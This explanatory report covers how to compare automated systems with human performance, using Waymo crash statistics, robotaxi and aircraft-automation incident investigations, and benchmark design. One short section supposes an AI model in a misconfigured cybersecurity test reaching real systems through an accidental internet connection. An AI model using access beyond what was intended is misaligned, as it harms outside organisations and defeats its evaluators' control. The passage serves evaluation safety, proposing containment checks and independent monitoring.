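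The driver's supervision matters most when interpreting the collision rate. Suppose the software alone would cause a major collision every 51,000 miles, and the driver prevents 99 out of 100 of them. Together they would go 5.1 million miles between major collisions, even though the software alone would be almost 14 times as dangerous as the average driver. Software that hardly ever needs help could produce the same rate. Since the combined rate can't distinguish between these cases, it isn't evidence for letting the car drive without supervision.

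Crash rates for automated driving also depend on whether they include crashes that happen just after the driver takes over. The federal reporting rule covers crashes in which the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before, and Teoh and colleagues counted a crash against the automation if a supervisor had grabbed the wheel to try to avoid it. A company that looked back over a shorter period would leave out some of the software's failures.

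The mix of roads can also make a system look safer than human drivers when it isn't. People may prefer to use driver assistance on freeways, where there are no crossing cars or pedestrians. If human drivers had 0.6 major collisions per million miles on freeways and 1.85 on other roads, and did a third of their driving on freeways, they would average 1.43, or one collision every 699,000 miles. A system that was exactly as safe on each kind of road, but did three quarters of its driving on freeways, would average 0.91, or one every 1.1 million miles. Its collision rate would be 36% lower only because it did more of its driving on freeways.

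Comparing crash rates with a national average adds another mismatch. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Gets Scientific* (2026) reports that Waymo's research found drivers on surface streets in Memphis were in fatal crashes at 8.4 times the rate of drivers in Boston. Feng Guo, a statistician at Virginia Tech, told Autonomous Vehicle International that a meaningful assessment has to account for region, road type and time of day. A company whose customers live mainly in safer places would have a lower crash rate than the national average even if its software did not make driving safer.

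The definition of a major collision has to match too. If the company counts only crashes in which its own car's airbags went off, it can't compare them with human crashes in which any vehicle's airbags did. In the areas where Waymo operates, human drivers have 1.06 crashes per million miles in which their own car's airbags go off, and 1.61 in which any vehicle's do. Confusing the two rates would make an ordinary car look about a third safer than it is.

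Even so, these problems probably don't explain all of a sevenfold difference. The road mix in the example accounts for a factor of about 1.6, and a mismatch over airbags would account for 1.5. The age of the cars might add a factor of 1.2, judging by the insurance study. Multiplied together, these come to about 2.9. The remaining factor of 2.5 could be a real benefit of supervised use of the system, or it could be due to drivers switching it off in difficult conditions. Comparing these crash rates with those of Teslas of the same age driven by hand on the same roads, separately for freeways and streets, would help to settle this.

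### Companies that publish no mileage

Waymo is the only company in the IIHS study whose crash rate can be calculated. IIHS also counted 50 police-reportable crashes involving cars from Cruise, which has since shut down, 10 involving Zoox cars, and 10 involving other companies' cars. NHTSA requires companies to report crashes but not miles driven, so nobody can say whether those numbers are good or bad.

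Even sorting the crashes in the federal data can give misleading results. Waymo enters "none" for the driver of a driverless car, while Cruise entered a remote operator. Jang found that selecting the crashes marked "none" between 2021 and 2024 yields 455 Waymo incidents and one from another company, so a study of driverless cars that used this filter would cover almost only Waymo. Towing is also an unreliable sign of severity, because companies often recover a car that can't resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight. In the full set of reports up to 2026, the automated car was the only vehicle towed in 791 crashes, and it was usually stationary when someone else hit it.

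### Whose evidence it is

Most of the evidence comes from Waymo, which has a commercial interest in the result. Phil Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon engineer who specialises in the safety of automated cars, told Infobae that summary figures like these can serve as public relations and play down rare failures, traffic jams and minor incidents. An injury rate doesn't measure blocked streets, and the school-bus and freeway incidents that regulators have investigated would barely affect it.

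The injury rate itself may still be right. NHTSA can take action against Waymo if its crash reports have gaps, the figures for human drivers come from state and federal records, and outsiders can download the data and repeat the calculation, as some have. Waymo thanks two of them, Tim Lee and Edouard Hesse, for prompting some of the changes in its October 2024 release. In that release, Waymo began to include injuries of unknown severity, which added several crashes to its injury count. It also introduced the location adjustment, which worked in its favour.

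The IIHS study is the best answer to the objection, but it isn't wholly independent. Its driverless mileage comes from Waymo, and the companies wrote the crash descriptions that its researchers read. Two of its three authors had also helped Waymo staff write a checklist for such studies. These ties would matter more if the difference between the crash rates were small. Waymo's injury crash rate would match the human rate only if its cars had driven about 48 million miles instead of the 271 million it reported, and an exaggeration that large would be hard to hide.

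The companies' crash descriptions are a more realistic weakness. Jang found that 18% of crashes in which an airbag went off looked too minor to report, because the company's description never mentioned the airbag. IIHS avoided this error by also checking the separate airbag entry. The output of Jang's language model also tended to follow the companies' framing. In 26 crashes, the recorded point of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the model classified only seven that way. Human readers may be less influenced by the framing, though nobody has tested them on the same cases.

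Reading every crash description by hand won't work for much longer as fleets grow. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, thinks the current federal system is inadequate for monitoring a large expansion. Mandatory mileage reports, split by city, type of road and whether anyone was at the wheel, would let outsiders calculate crash rates for every company without depending on companies to volunteer the data.

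They would also make it easier to notice if a driverless car became less safe. Waymo's headline reduction in injury crashes pools every version of its software since the service began. It was 82% both in Waymo (2026), which covers the period to March, and in the figures to June. The taxis drove about 50 million miles between those dates. If a faulty update had doubled their injury crash rate for that whole quarter, the pooled reduction would have fallen only to about 79%.

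## Incident investigations of misapplied systems

In August 2025 Waymo released a software update that made its cars worse at stopping for school buses. No collision resulted, so the fault did not affect the company's injury-crash rate. It was discovered because police wrote citations, cameras recorded some of the violations, and Waymo's engineers noticed the violations becoming more common.

Investigators start from the failure and work back to establish what the system detected, what it did next and who could have stopped it. They often find that the first repair fixed only one of several causes.

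### School buses

All 50 American states require drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. In Atlanta in 2025, a Waymo car stopped for a bus, then drove around its front and down its left side while students were getting off on the right. NHTSA opened an investigation that October.

Waymo explained the fault in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The August update changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, a car that had stopped for a school bus could calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on to clear the path. The feature had not caused this behaviour before the update.

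The first known case was on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October, and Waymo finished installing a fix on 17 November. In December it recalled 3,067 vehicles and reported 12 related citations and no collisions.

The correction dealt with a real fault, but evidently not with the whole problem. Austin's school district had counted 20 citations by 1 December, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025), so at least eight were not among the 12 that Waymo attributed to the update. On 20 November the district had asked Waymo to keep its cars away during the hours when buses load and unload, until the company could guarantee that they would obey the law. The district said that Waymo refused. When CBS News asked about the federal investigation, Waymo pointed to its fivefold reduction in injury crashes, which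 doesn't measure whether its cars stop for school buses.

A case from January 2026 had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents, describes it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the morning of 12 January, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students on the other side of the road. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus during the same stop, four of them before the Waymo car did.

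Here the car was right to wait, and a human answer made it go. The mismatch is that Waymo let a remote assistant release the car with one word, even though a wrong "No" could endanger a child and a wrong "Yes" would only have kept an empty car waiting. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, but requiring both the software and the assistant to clear the car before it left would probably have prevented the violation. Suppose each wrongly clears the car to pass one active school bus in 100, and their mistakes are unrelated. Under this rule, the car would wrongly pass one in 10,000. It would also wait needlessly more often, but that seems acceptable near a school bus.

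In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents it had identified came after Waymo finished the correction, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The correction may still have reduced the rate of incidents, because the fault had been active for only about two months beforehand and the period since is longer. If there had been 20 incidents in the eight weeks before the correction and 24 in the 16 weeks after it, for example, most would have come afterwards even though the weekly rate had fallen by 40%. Outsiders can't calculate the actual change because, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out, the total is hidden in the public filing.

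Waymo says it has received no citations over school buses since March 2026, which is encouraging, although schools were closed for part of that time. The query is still open. Whatever its findings on the rate, the incidents after November 2025 show that the software correction was not enough by itself, and the January case shows one reason why.

Testing each new release on a range of stopped buses might have caught the August fault before any car drove on the street with it. Once the violations had begun, the school district's proposal would have prevented most of the later ones, but it would have reduced service by a few hours a day.

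### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026) reports that the flood washed the car off the road.

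The car detected the floodwater correctly but made the wrong decision. McDermid and colleagues analyse such failures separately from errors in a system's model of the world. The defect affected faster roads, where the software could slow for floodwater without stopping. Stopping on a fast road risks a rear-end collision, which may be why the software only slowed, though Waymo's filing gives no reason.

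Waymo narrowed its cars' operating conditions the same day, using weather controls and map changes to keep them away from fast roads that might flood. It then recalled 3,791 vehicles. But in May, according to CBS News, it paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, so the April limits had probably not covered every flood. By October, Waymo said it had fixed the problem.

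This was a mismatch of conditions, because nobody had shown that the cars would make the right decision in such weather. Restrictions like those of 20 April could have prevented the accident if Waymo had imposed them before the storm. Heavy rain is easier to plan for than a pedestrian stepping out, because a taxi company can check the forecast and decline trips in advance. But a forecast won't identify every flooded underpass, so the cars also need a rule to stop safely short of water they can't assess.

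### Freeway work zones

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (NHTSA, 2026) covers the failures of spring 2026, and *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes those of the autumn. *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* (Tiền Phong) adds the dates of Waymo's responses in November.

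| Date (2026) | Failure | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars pass ramp-closure signs and enter planned work zones in Phoenix | Waymo limits freeway driving until it has improved its cars' information about closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes in the Bay Area | Waymo pauses freeway driving on 19 May and decides on a recall on 8 June |
| 16–29 June | | Waymo updates the software of 3,871 cars and starts returning to freeways on 25 June |
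| 1 October–6 November | Eight cars enter closed lanes | Waymo changes its operating limits on 6 November |
| 9 November | Three cars enter a work zone on Route 101 near Burlingame, California | Waymo adds restrictions on 10 and 11 November |
| 10 November | A car tries to pass police who are slowing traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, and briefly drives on the shoulder | California's DMV bars Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November |
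| 19 November | | Waymo files a new recall, covering 4,488 cars |

The spring failures had at least two causes. In Phoenix the cars did not recognise the signs. In the Bay Area, according to Waymo's filing, they failed to recognise the work zone, gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The software there may have treated a closed lane as a way around those hazards. This resembles the school-bus fault, where a rule against blocking a bus outweighed the rule to stay stopped. Testing each rule separately may not show what the car will do when two of them conflict.

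Some of these cars had passengers. Elliot Slade told CBS News that in May his taxi sped up as it drove through a construction zone with police behind it, and that he and his fiancée thought they were going to die. The taxi eventually left the freeway and drove into a residential area.

Each repair addressed only part of the problem. Better information about planned closures helps with failures like the one in Phoenix, but a car also has to recognise a closure from the cones in front of it. The June update was broader. It improved recognition of work zones, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, slowed the car when it might be in one, and allowed remote staff to do more. Even so, according to Tiền Phong, the eight cars in October and early November misread closures marked with cones, patrol vehicles or construction vehicles. The Burlingame entries came three days after the new limits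 of 6 November. Phil Koopman had already complained of a pattern after the June recall, in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*.

The June update may still have helped. Waymo added freeway service in Austin in September, so it was driving in more places by the autumn, and nobody outside the company can compare the rates before and after the update without its freeway mileage. The DMV based its decision on recurrence rather than rates. It called the driverless freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering zones where people were working, despite an earlier restriction and corrective measures.

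The order stays in force until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to work zones, emergency vehicles and similar situations. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides after California DMV says the robotaxis* (2026) reported that Waymo also stopped driverless freeway trips in its other markets. Waymo said it would keep testing with specialists at the wheel. According to Rivers, it had no permanent remedy by 30 November.

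This is the clearest mismatch of conditions in Waymo's record. Its long experience on surface streets did not show that its cars could handle freeway closures, where traffic is faster and crews rearrange the lanes overnight. Waymo could have staged many different closures on a test track and kept a driver at the wheel on real freeways until the cars had handled many of them. After the April entries, it could also have kept the cars off freeways until they passed tests on closures missing from its maps. These steps would have delayed the service by months, but Waymo's approach led to two pauses and a ban.

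### An officer hidden by traffic

On 8 May 2026 a Waymo car stopped at an intersection after recognising a hand signal from an officer directing traffic. Crossing vehicles then blocked its view of the officer. When the intersection looked clear, the car moved off without a new signal and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) and Tiền Phong give this sequence. The collision appears to match an Austin crash in the federal reports reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*. In that crash, the car was moving at 8 mph and nobody reported an injury.

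The software recognised the officer's order but dropped it when it lost sight of the officer. A human driver would normally assume that an order to stop still applied after a passing truck blocked the view. The mismatch is again in the operating conditions, because the car could obey an officer who stayed in view, but traffic at real intersections can block that view. A rule to hold the last order until the officer gives another, or a remote assistant confirms that the way is clear, would have kept the car stopped.

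Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November, six months after the crash, and filed a recall on 19 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Waymo says it has found no other collision linked to the fault, but there could have been other cases in which a car moved off against an order and nothing was in its way.

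### The child in Santa Monica

A Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. It was drop-off time, and other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) describes a child running out from behind a double-parked SUV. The NTSB's preliminary findings, reported in Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), differ somewhat: the girl got out of the last of five vehicles queuing at an intersection and crossed quickly between it and the vehicle ahead. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph. It braked and hit her near its right headlight. She fell, got up and walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

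Waymo says its car slowed to under 6 mph before contact and that this made the impact much less severe than it would have been with an attentive human driver, according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Because They Might Enter Freeway Construction* (2026).

The claim is plausible if the human driver also approaches at 17 mph. Under hard braking of 7 metres per second squared, a car needs about 3.6 metres to slow from 17 to 6 mph. A driver who started braking 0.2 seconds later would have hit the girl at about 12 mph, and one who started 0.5 seconds later would have hit her at the full 17 mph.

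NHTSA is asking instead whether the car should have been going more slowly near a school at drop-off time. A car braking equally hard from 12 mph stops in about 2 metres, so it would have stopped short of the girl if braking had begun at the same distance from her. By these figures, even a driver who reacted a quarter of a second later than the software would have stopped just short of her at that speed. The answer therefore depends on how fast a careful person would drive past that queue. A comparison that gives the human driver the car's own speed assumes that a careful person would have driven that fast. Waymo's attentive-driver model had the same limitation in the reconstructed Arizona crashes.

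Both federal investigations were still open in November, so nobody has established that this was a misapplication. If it was, the system was unsuited to the conditions, and the obvious remedy would be a lower speed near schools at drop-off and pick-up times. NHTSA is also examining what happened after the impact, when a remote assistant called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, where it waited for the police.

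### How the failures fit with a low crash rate

Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers on the streets where Waymo has compared the two. The incidents above hardly affect that result. If all 13 of the spring work-zone entries had injured someone and the comparison had included freeways, Waymo's count of injury crashes to June would have risen from about 182 to 195, and the reduction compared with human drivers would have been 81% instead of 82%.

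A crash rate averages the danger over all miles, but a particular failure threatens only the people nearby. Waymo provides over half a million trips a week, so 11 entries into closed lanes in less than six weeks come to roughly one in 260,000 trips. A passenger could ride every day for a lifetime without experiencing one. But a road worker needs to know how often a Waymo car that approaches a closure drives into it. That rate must be higher, because most trips never go near a freeway closure, but nobody outside Waymo knows how much higher.

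Cars running identical software also share its faults, so many can fail at about the same time. Seven cars entered closed freeway lanes on a single day in May because of the same fault. A fleet can therefore have a good record for months and then fail repeatedly in one kind of situation.

The number of crashes can also grow while the crash rate falls. According to the Los Angeles Times, crashes involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company put more cars on the road, while the rate per million miles was falling.

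None of this makes the crash rate misleading as a measure of how often the cars crash, and California's order still allows the cars on the kind of streets where Waymo measured that rate.

### Uber's test car in Arizona

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car with a supervisor at the wheel hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. It was the first pedestrian death involving an automated car. *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (Macrae, 2022) reanalysed the NTSB's findings, along with company documents and press reports.

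| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds before impact | The software detects Herzberg, then switches between classing her as a vehicle, a bicycle and "other" |
| 1.5 seconds before | It treats her as a stationary object in the car's lane and adjusts its path slightly |
| 1.2 seconds before | It classes her as a bicycle and identifies an emergency, but delays any response for a second |
| 0.2 seconds before | It sounds an alarm but does not begin emergency braking |
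| Impact | The car is travelling at 39 mph |
| 0.7 seconds after | The supervisor brakes |

Each time the software reclassified the pedestrian, it lost access to the path it had recorded for her, so it could not work out that she was crossing. Uber had also not designed it to predict where a pedestrian outside a crosswalk was heading. Jaywalking was foreseeable, because supervisors regularly encountered it during the tests and Uber trained them to look out for it.

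Uber had built in the one-second delay to check for false alarms and avoid needless hard braking. The car was travelling at 39 mph and was about 21 metres away when the software identified the emergency, so the delay used up almost all the remaining time. Immediate full braking at 7 metres per second squared would have slowed the car to about 7 mph by the time it reached her. The car would also have arrived about 0.8 seconds later, long enough for a person to walk roughly a metre. Police calculated that she had needed only another 2.1 feet (64 centimetres) to get clear. Real brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the margin would have been smaller, but even partial braking would have made the impact much less severe.

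Volvo, the car's manufacturer, had fitted it with another emergency braking system, but Uber disabled that system whenever its own software was driving. Uber's software did not brake hard when a crash was imminent, because its designers expected the supervisor to intervene.

The supervisor looked away from the road for 34% of the trip, and looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. Records indicate that her phone was streaming a television show. That is a serious personal failure, but experiments on supervision suggest that attention would fade on a route that Uber's cars had driven around 50,000 times. Five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one. It had no system for checking whether the remaining person was watching the road, and she could not have reacted to an alarm that sounded 0.2 seconds before impact.

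Uber divided the work poorly between person and machine, depending on the supervisor to handle emergencies without monitoring whether she was paying attention. Any of several measures might have saved Herzberg, including leaving Volvo's automatic braking on, braking immediately and warning the supervisor 1.2 seconds before impact, or keeping a second person in the car. Macrae attributes the lack of such measures to the organisation. Uber's test programme had no formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager, and the company could put new software on public roads without a defined set of track tests. Staff who saw a danger had no authority to stop the testing.

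### Two systems that override pilots

If a supervisor can't react in time, that is an argument for letting the machine take over. Two aircraft systems took over from pilots, with opposite results. Neither uses machine learning, but both act without waiting for the pilot's approval.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) has been in service on American F-16 fighters since 2014. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground and the pilot has not responded, the system rolls it upright, pulls it up and returns control. The pilot can override the system at any time. It waits until almost the last moment, by which time a pilot who was conscious and aware of the danger would already have acted. The designers' first priority was to do no harm, their second was not to impede the pilot, and their third was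 to prevent a crash.

In 2016 a student pilot passed out during a hard turn over Arizona, and his F-16 dived towards the ground. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulled the aircraft out of the dive. By 2019 the US Air Force credited the system with saving at least seven pilots. These cases are unusually convincing because flight recordings show where the aircraft was heading before the system acted.

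Boeing added the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to the 737 MAX because the aircraft's larger engines tended to push its nose up in some conditions. When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved part of the tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. If the pilots corrected the movement and the sensor still gave a high reading, MCAS acted again a few seconds later.

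On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX took off from Jakarta with an angle-of-attack sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS, an automatic flight-control function, pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. On the aircraft's previous flight, another crew had faced the same fault and landed safely after cutting power to the electric motor that adjusts the horizontal stabilizer on the tail. Indonesian investigators found that this crew's maintenance report left out much of what had happened. In March 2019, a faulty sensor reading activated MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX, which crashed, killing 157 people.

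The problem with MCAS, the automated flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, was how much authority it had. During development, Boeing increased the maximum tail movement per activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees and extended MCAS to ordinary low-speed flight. It assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction and counter it within seconds, but left MCAS out of their manuals. The crews had to identify an unfamiliar failure while several other warnings were going off.

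A needless pull-up by Auto GCAS usually takes an aircraft away from the ground, whereas a needless activation of MCAS after take-off pushed the aircraft towards it. MCAS therefore needed much stronger evidence than Auto GCAS before acting, but it acted on less. Comparing both sensors would have prevented the repeated activations in these two accidents. Boeing's revised MCAS compares them and switches itself off if they disagree. It acts only once for each high reading from both sensors, and never with more force than the pilots can counter with the control column. American regulators allowed the aircraft to fly again in November 2020.

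### Tests that could reach real systems

Software can also operate outside its intended conditions when the restrictions on it are incomplete. Suppose a company wants to test an AI model's cybersecurity skills only on practice targets, but someone misconfigures the test and leaves the model connected to the internet. The model might then break into a real organisation's systems.

The model would be doing the kind of task the evaluators had set, but the environment would not be what they believed it was. As a result, the model would have wider access than anyone had intended. Someone who looked only at the test scores could conclude that the evaluation was going well.

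The company could reduce this risk without changing the model. Before each run, an evaluator can check from inside the test environment that nothing outside it is reachable. Monitoring that is independent of the test can stop a run if any connection goes beyond the approved targets. These precautions matter more for capable models, because a weak one might do nothing with an accidental connection, so a test of dangerous abilities needs barriers designed for a model that has those abilities.

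### How often such failures occur

The number of incidents depends heavily on who counts them. The AI Incident Database (2026), a public collection of reports about harm from AI, has one record for all 13 times Waymo cars entered work zones in the spring. Another database might list 13 incidents, and the recall covered 3,871 vehicles. None of these figures measures how likely a car is to enter the next work zone it encounters.

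Some failures are also much easier to notice than others. The bus in the January incident had cameras that photograph vehicles passing its stop arm. In a district without them, the same violation might go unrecorded unless Waymo detected it, so Austin's count may be higher than Atlanta's six known cases partly because the two districts look for violations differently. Five human drivers also broke the law by passing the same bus. To compare human drivers with Waymo's cars fairly, investigators would need to know how many vehicles of each kind met a stopped bus and how many of them waited.

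A period without failures has the same problem. If Waymo's cars had met 3,000 stopped buses since March without one violation, the true rate could plausibly be as high as one in 1,000, because cars with that rate would get through 3,000 stops without a violation about 5% of the time. If they had met only 300, the rate could be as high as one in 100. Waymo's report of no citations doesn't include the number of buses the cars met, and a violation leads to a citation only if somebody sees and reports it. Measuring the rate would require recording every stopped bus the cars met, including those where they waited until the stop arm folded back.

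## How to make a fair comparison

A company can easily count the stopped buses its cars meet if it plans to before they set out, but it can hardly reconstruct the count afterwards. The same is true of the data for most comparisons between people and machines, so an evaluator should start from the decision somebody has to make, work out what evidence would settle it, and only then look for data.

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues that records kept for a regulator don't become evidence for a comparison just because they count similar-looking events. Under California's older rules, for example, companies testing automated cars reported each disengagement, meaning an occasion when the automation switched off or the test driver took over. A low rate might mean good software, easy routes or test drivers who were slow to intervene. The reports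 also left out testing in simulation, on private tracks and in other states, and California's DMV doesn't present them as a comparison between companies.

Lin and colleagues list five ways in which such data can fail to support a claim. The event may not measure the ability in question, the number of chances for it to happen may be unknown, the conditions may differ, companies may record events differently, or the party with the best data may have a stake in the result. They propose that evaluators settle all five points in writing before they interpret the data. The proposal is sensible, but the paper doesn't test it on any system. Compliance reports can still be useful. The IIHS study of Waymo relied on them, but only after its researchers had made them comparable with police records.

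### Ask a narrow question

*RAVE checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed guidance on crash studies. The group that wrote it included staff from Waymo, Cruise, IIHS, insurers and universities. Its 15 recommendations cover study quality, openness and the interpretation of results. One is to ask a specific question. Data can show whether an automated car has fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than people driving in the same area, but whether it is "safer than human drivers" is too broad to answer. The specific wording also makes clear that the answer won't cover deaths or other cities.

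The evaluator should write the question down before seeing any results. Suppose a car is exactly as safe as human drivers, and an analyst compares the two in 20 independent subgroups, using a test that gives a false positive 5% of the time. The chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. An analyst who reports only the subgroup with the false positive will seem to have found a real difference. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* therefore recommends that developers publish their human benchmarks before the cars have driven many miles, so that outsiders can object to the method before anyone knows which side it favours. Five Waymo employees, including Scanlon and Kusano, wrote the paper, but its advice would also restrict Waymo.

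### Choose the people

The right human benchmark depends on the decision:

| Human benchmark | What the comparison can show |
|---|---|
| Everyone who does the task now | Whether the machine would reduce today's harm |
| A sober, rested and attentive person | Whether it does as well as people ought to |
| A recognised expert | Whether it could match the best care available |
| The people it would replace | Whether this hospital or company would do better with it |

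When the decision is about one deployment, the system should first be compared with the people it would replace, because other people may not be available to do the work. But a system that outperforms only exhausted or drunk people may still fall short of what the public expects, so a careful evaluator reports more than one human benchmark.

Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues describe how the researcher Noah Goodall estimated a crash rate for careful drivers from studies that filmed ordinary people driving. In a made-up example, drivers average 4.0 injury crashes per million miles, and they are impaired or distracted on a fifth of those miles, which makes a crash four times as likely. If the careful rate is *r*, then 0.8*r* + 0.2 × 4*r* = 4.0, so *r* is 2.5. A car with 3.0 crashes per million miles would have 25% fewer than the average driver but 20% more than a careful one.

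The human score in a comparison can rest on weak evidence. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, traces the often-quoted human error rate of 5.1% on an image-labelling test to one person, who had practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500. In 2015 researchers used that number to announce the first model to surpass human performance. Much of the difficulty for people lay in telling dog breeds apart, and without the dogs the best human labeller's error rate fell below 1.3%. Chance alone could have moved the 5.1% by about a percentage point either way, and testing a different person could have moved it further.

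*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023), a paper on language tests, recommends training and paying the human participants properly, much as developers put effort into improving their systems. It also recommends publishing each person's answers. An average of 80% could come from ten people who all score about 80%, or from five who score 95% and five who score 65%. In the second case, a hospital might do better to retrain the five lower scorers than to buy a machine.

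*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a standard for how AI companies report tests of their models' abilities in chemistry and biology, including comparisons with experts. Under it, a company that uses a human baseline states how many people took part, their qualifications, how it recruited them, what resources they could use and how their test differed from the model's. A company without a human baseline explains why one wasn't appropriate or feasible and offers another point of reference. These disclosures help readers judge a baseline but don't ensure that it is good. A company could comply fully after testing only three students.

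### Give both sides the same chance

The person and the program should judge the same cases at the same stage, before anyone knows the outcome. If the program reads notes that a doctor wrote after two days of tests, it has an advantage over a doctor who decided in the first ten minutes. The program also must not have been trained on the test cases.

Giving a person and an AI system identical information can still be unfair to one of them. Doctors normally see the patient, so they can't use some of their skill when they have only a typed summary. An evaluator can run the test once with identical inputs, to see who makes better use of the same facts, and once under normal working conditions, to see who would do better on the ward. A hospital deciding what to install mainly needs the second result.

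### Count the same events over the same exposure

Both sides need the same definition of failure and the same kind of opportunity to fail. The RAVE checklist accepts several ways of doing this, including the ones that Waymo and IIHS used. When the best method is unclear, it recommends either showing how the result changes under different assumptions or choosing the assumptions that make the automated car look worse.

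Exposure can change even when a company stays in one city. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues report that during early driverless testing in San Francisco, the cars drove in areas where people crashed less often than the county average. After the commercial launch, the cars moved into denser areas, and the benchmark for human drivers rose to more than 30% above the county average. Using the county average throughout would have overestimated the cars' safety relative to human drivers during early testing and underestimated it after the launch.

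The RAVE checklist also recommends giving crashes per mile, not miles per crash. Suppose one car goes a million miles between crashes and its human benchmark goes 750,000, while another car goes 500,000 and its benchmark 250,000. Both cars go 250,000 miles longer between crashes than their benchmarks, but the first has 25% fewer crashes per mile and the second has 50% fewer.

The checklist requires a study to match units and reporting rules, but only recommends adjusting for differences in exposure. A study could therefore meet every requirement while comparing taxis in a dense city with drivers across a whole state, as long as it disclosed and discussed the problem. Readers who use the checklist to judge a study should treat the exposure adjustment as required too.

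### Weigh the errors and look inside the average

Some errors are more serious than others, so an evaluator has to decide how many of one kind are as bad as one of another. Suppose that in every 1,000 patients a program misses 4 cases of a disease and raises 60 false alarms, while doctors miss 6 and raise 40. The program misses 2 fewer cases but raises 20 more false alarms, so it does less harm only if a miss is worse than 10 false alarms. Stating that break-even figure is more useful than giving a single score, because patients and doctors can then judge whether a miss is that much worse.

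A machine can also do better than people on average but worse for a particular group. Waymo's separate figures for people outside cars show that, compared with human drivers, its taxis have 93% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians, 86% fewer that injure cyclists and 82% fewer that injure motorcyclists. The motorcycle figure is based on only about 8 crashes, where about 44 would be expected, so the true reduction could be anywhere from about 64% to 92%. The figures also don't separate children from adults, although a child near a school is one of the harder cases.

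Random testing is inefficient for finding rare failures. *Do Not Forget the Obvious* (2026) instead starts from known dangers, such as darkness, glare, crowds and pedestrians half hidden by a vehicle, and prioritizes the riskiest scenes. In a trial on pedestrian detection, this method found 98.5% of the critical failures, compared with 34.0% for random selection. It also marks conditions with too little evidence to judge. However, a test full of dangerous scenes overstates how often the system fails in ordinary use, so an evaluator also needs a random sample to estimate the overall failure rate.

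### How many miles are enough?

The most serious failures are often too rare to count. If a car has fatal crashes at an average rate of λ per mile, the chance that it drives *n* miles without one is e^(−λ*n*). To find the highest rate that is still plausible after *n* miles with no fatal crash, set that chance to 5%:

e^(−λ*n*) = 0.05, so λ*n* = 3.0 and λ = 3/*n*

If a system has no failures in n miles, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in n. At any higher rate, a record with no failures would occur less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it works for patients or stopped buses as well as miles.

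Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND. The American death rate was then 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. Dividing 3.0 by that rate shows that a driverless car would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to establish with 95% confidence that it is no worse than the average. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12 and a half years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone couldn't prove a car safe before its release.

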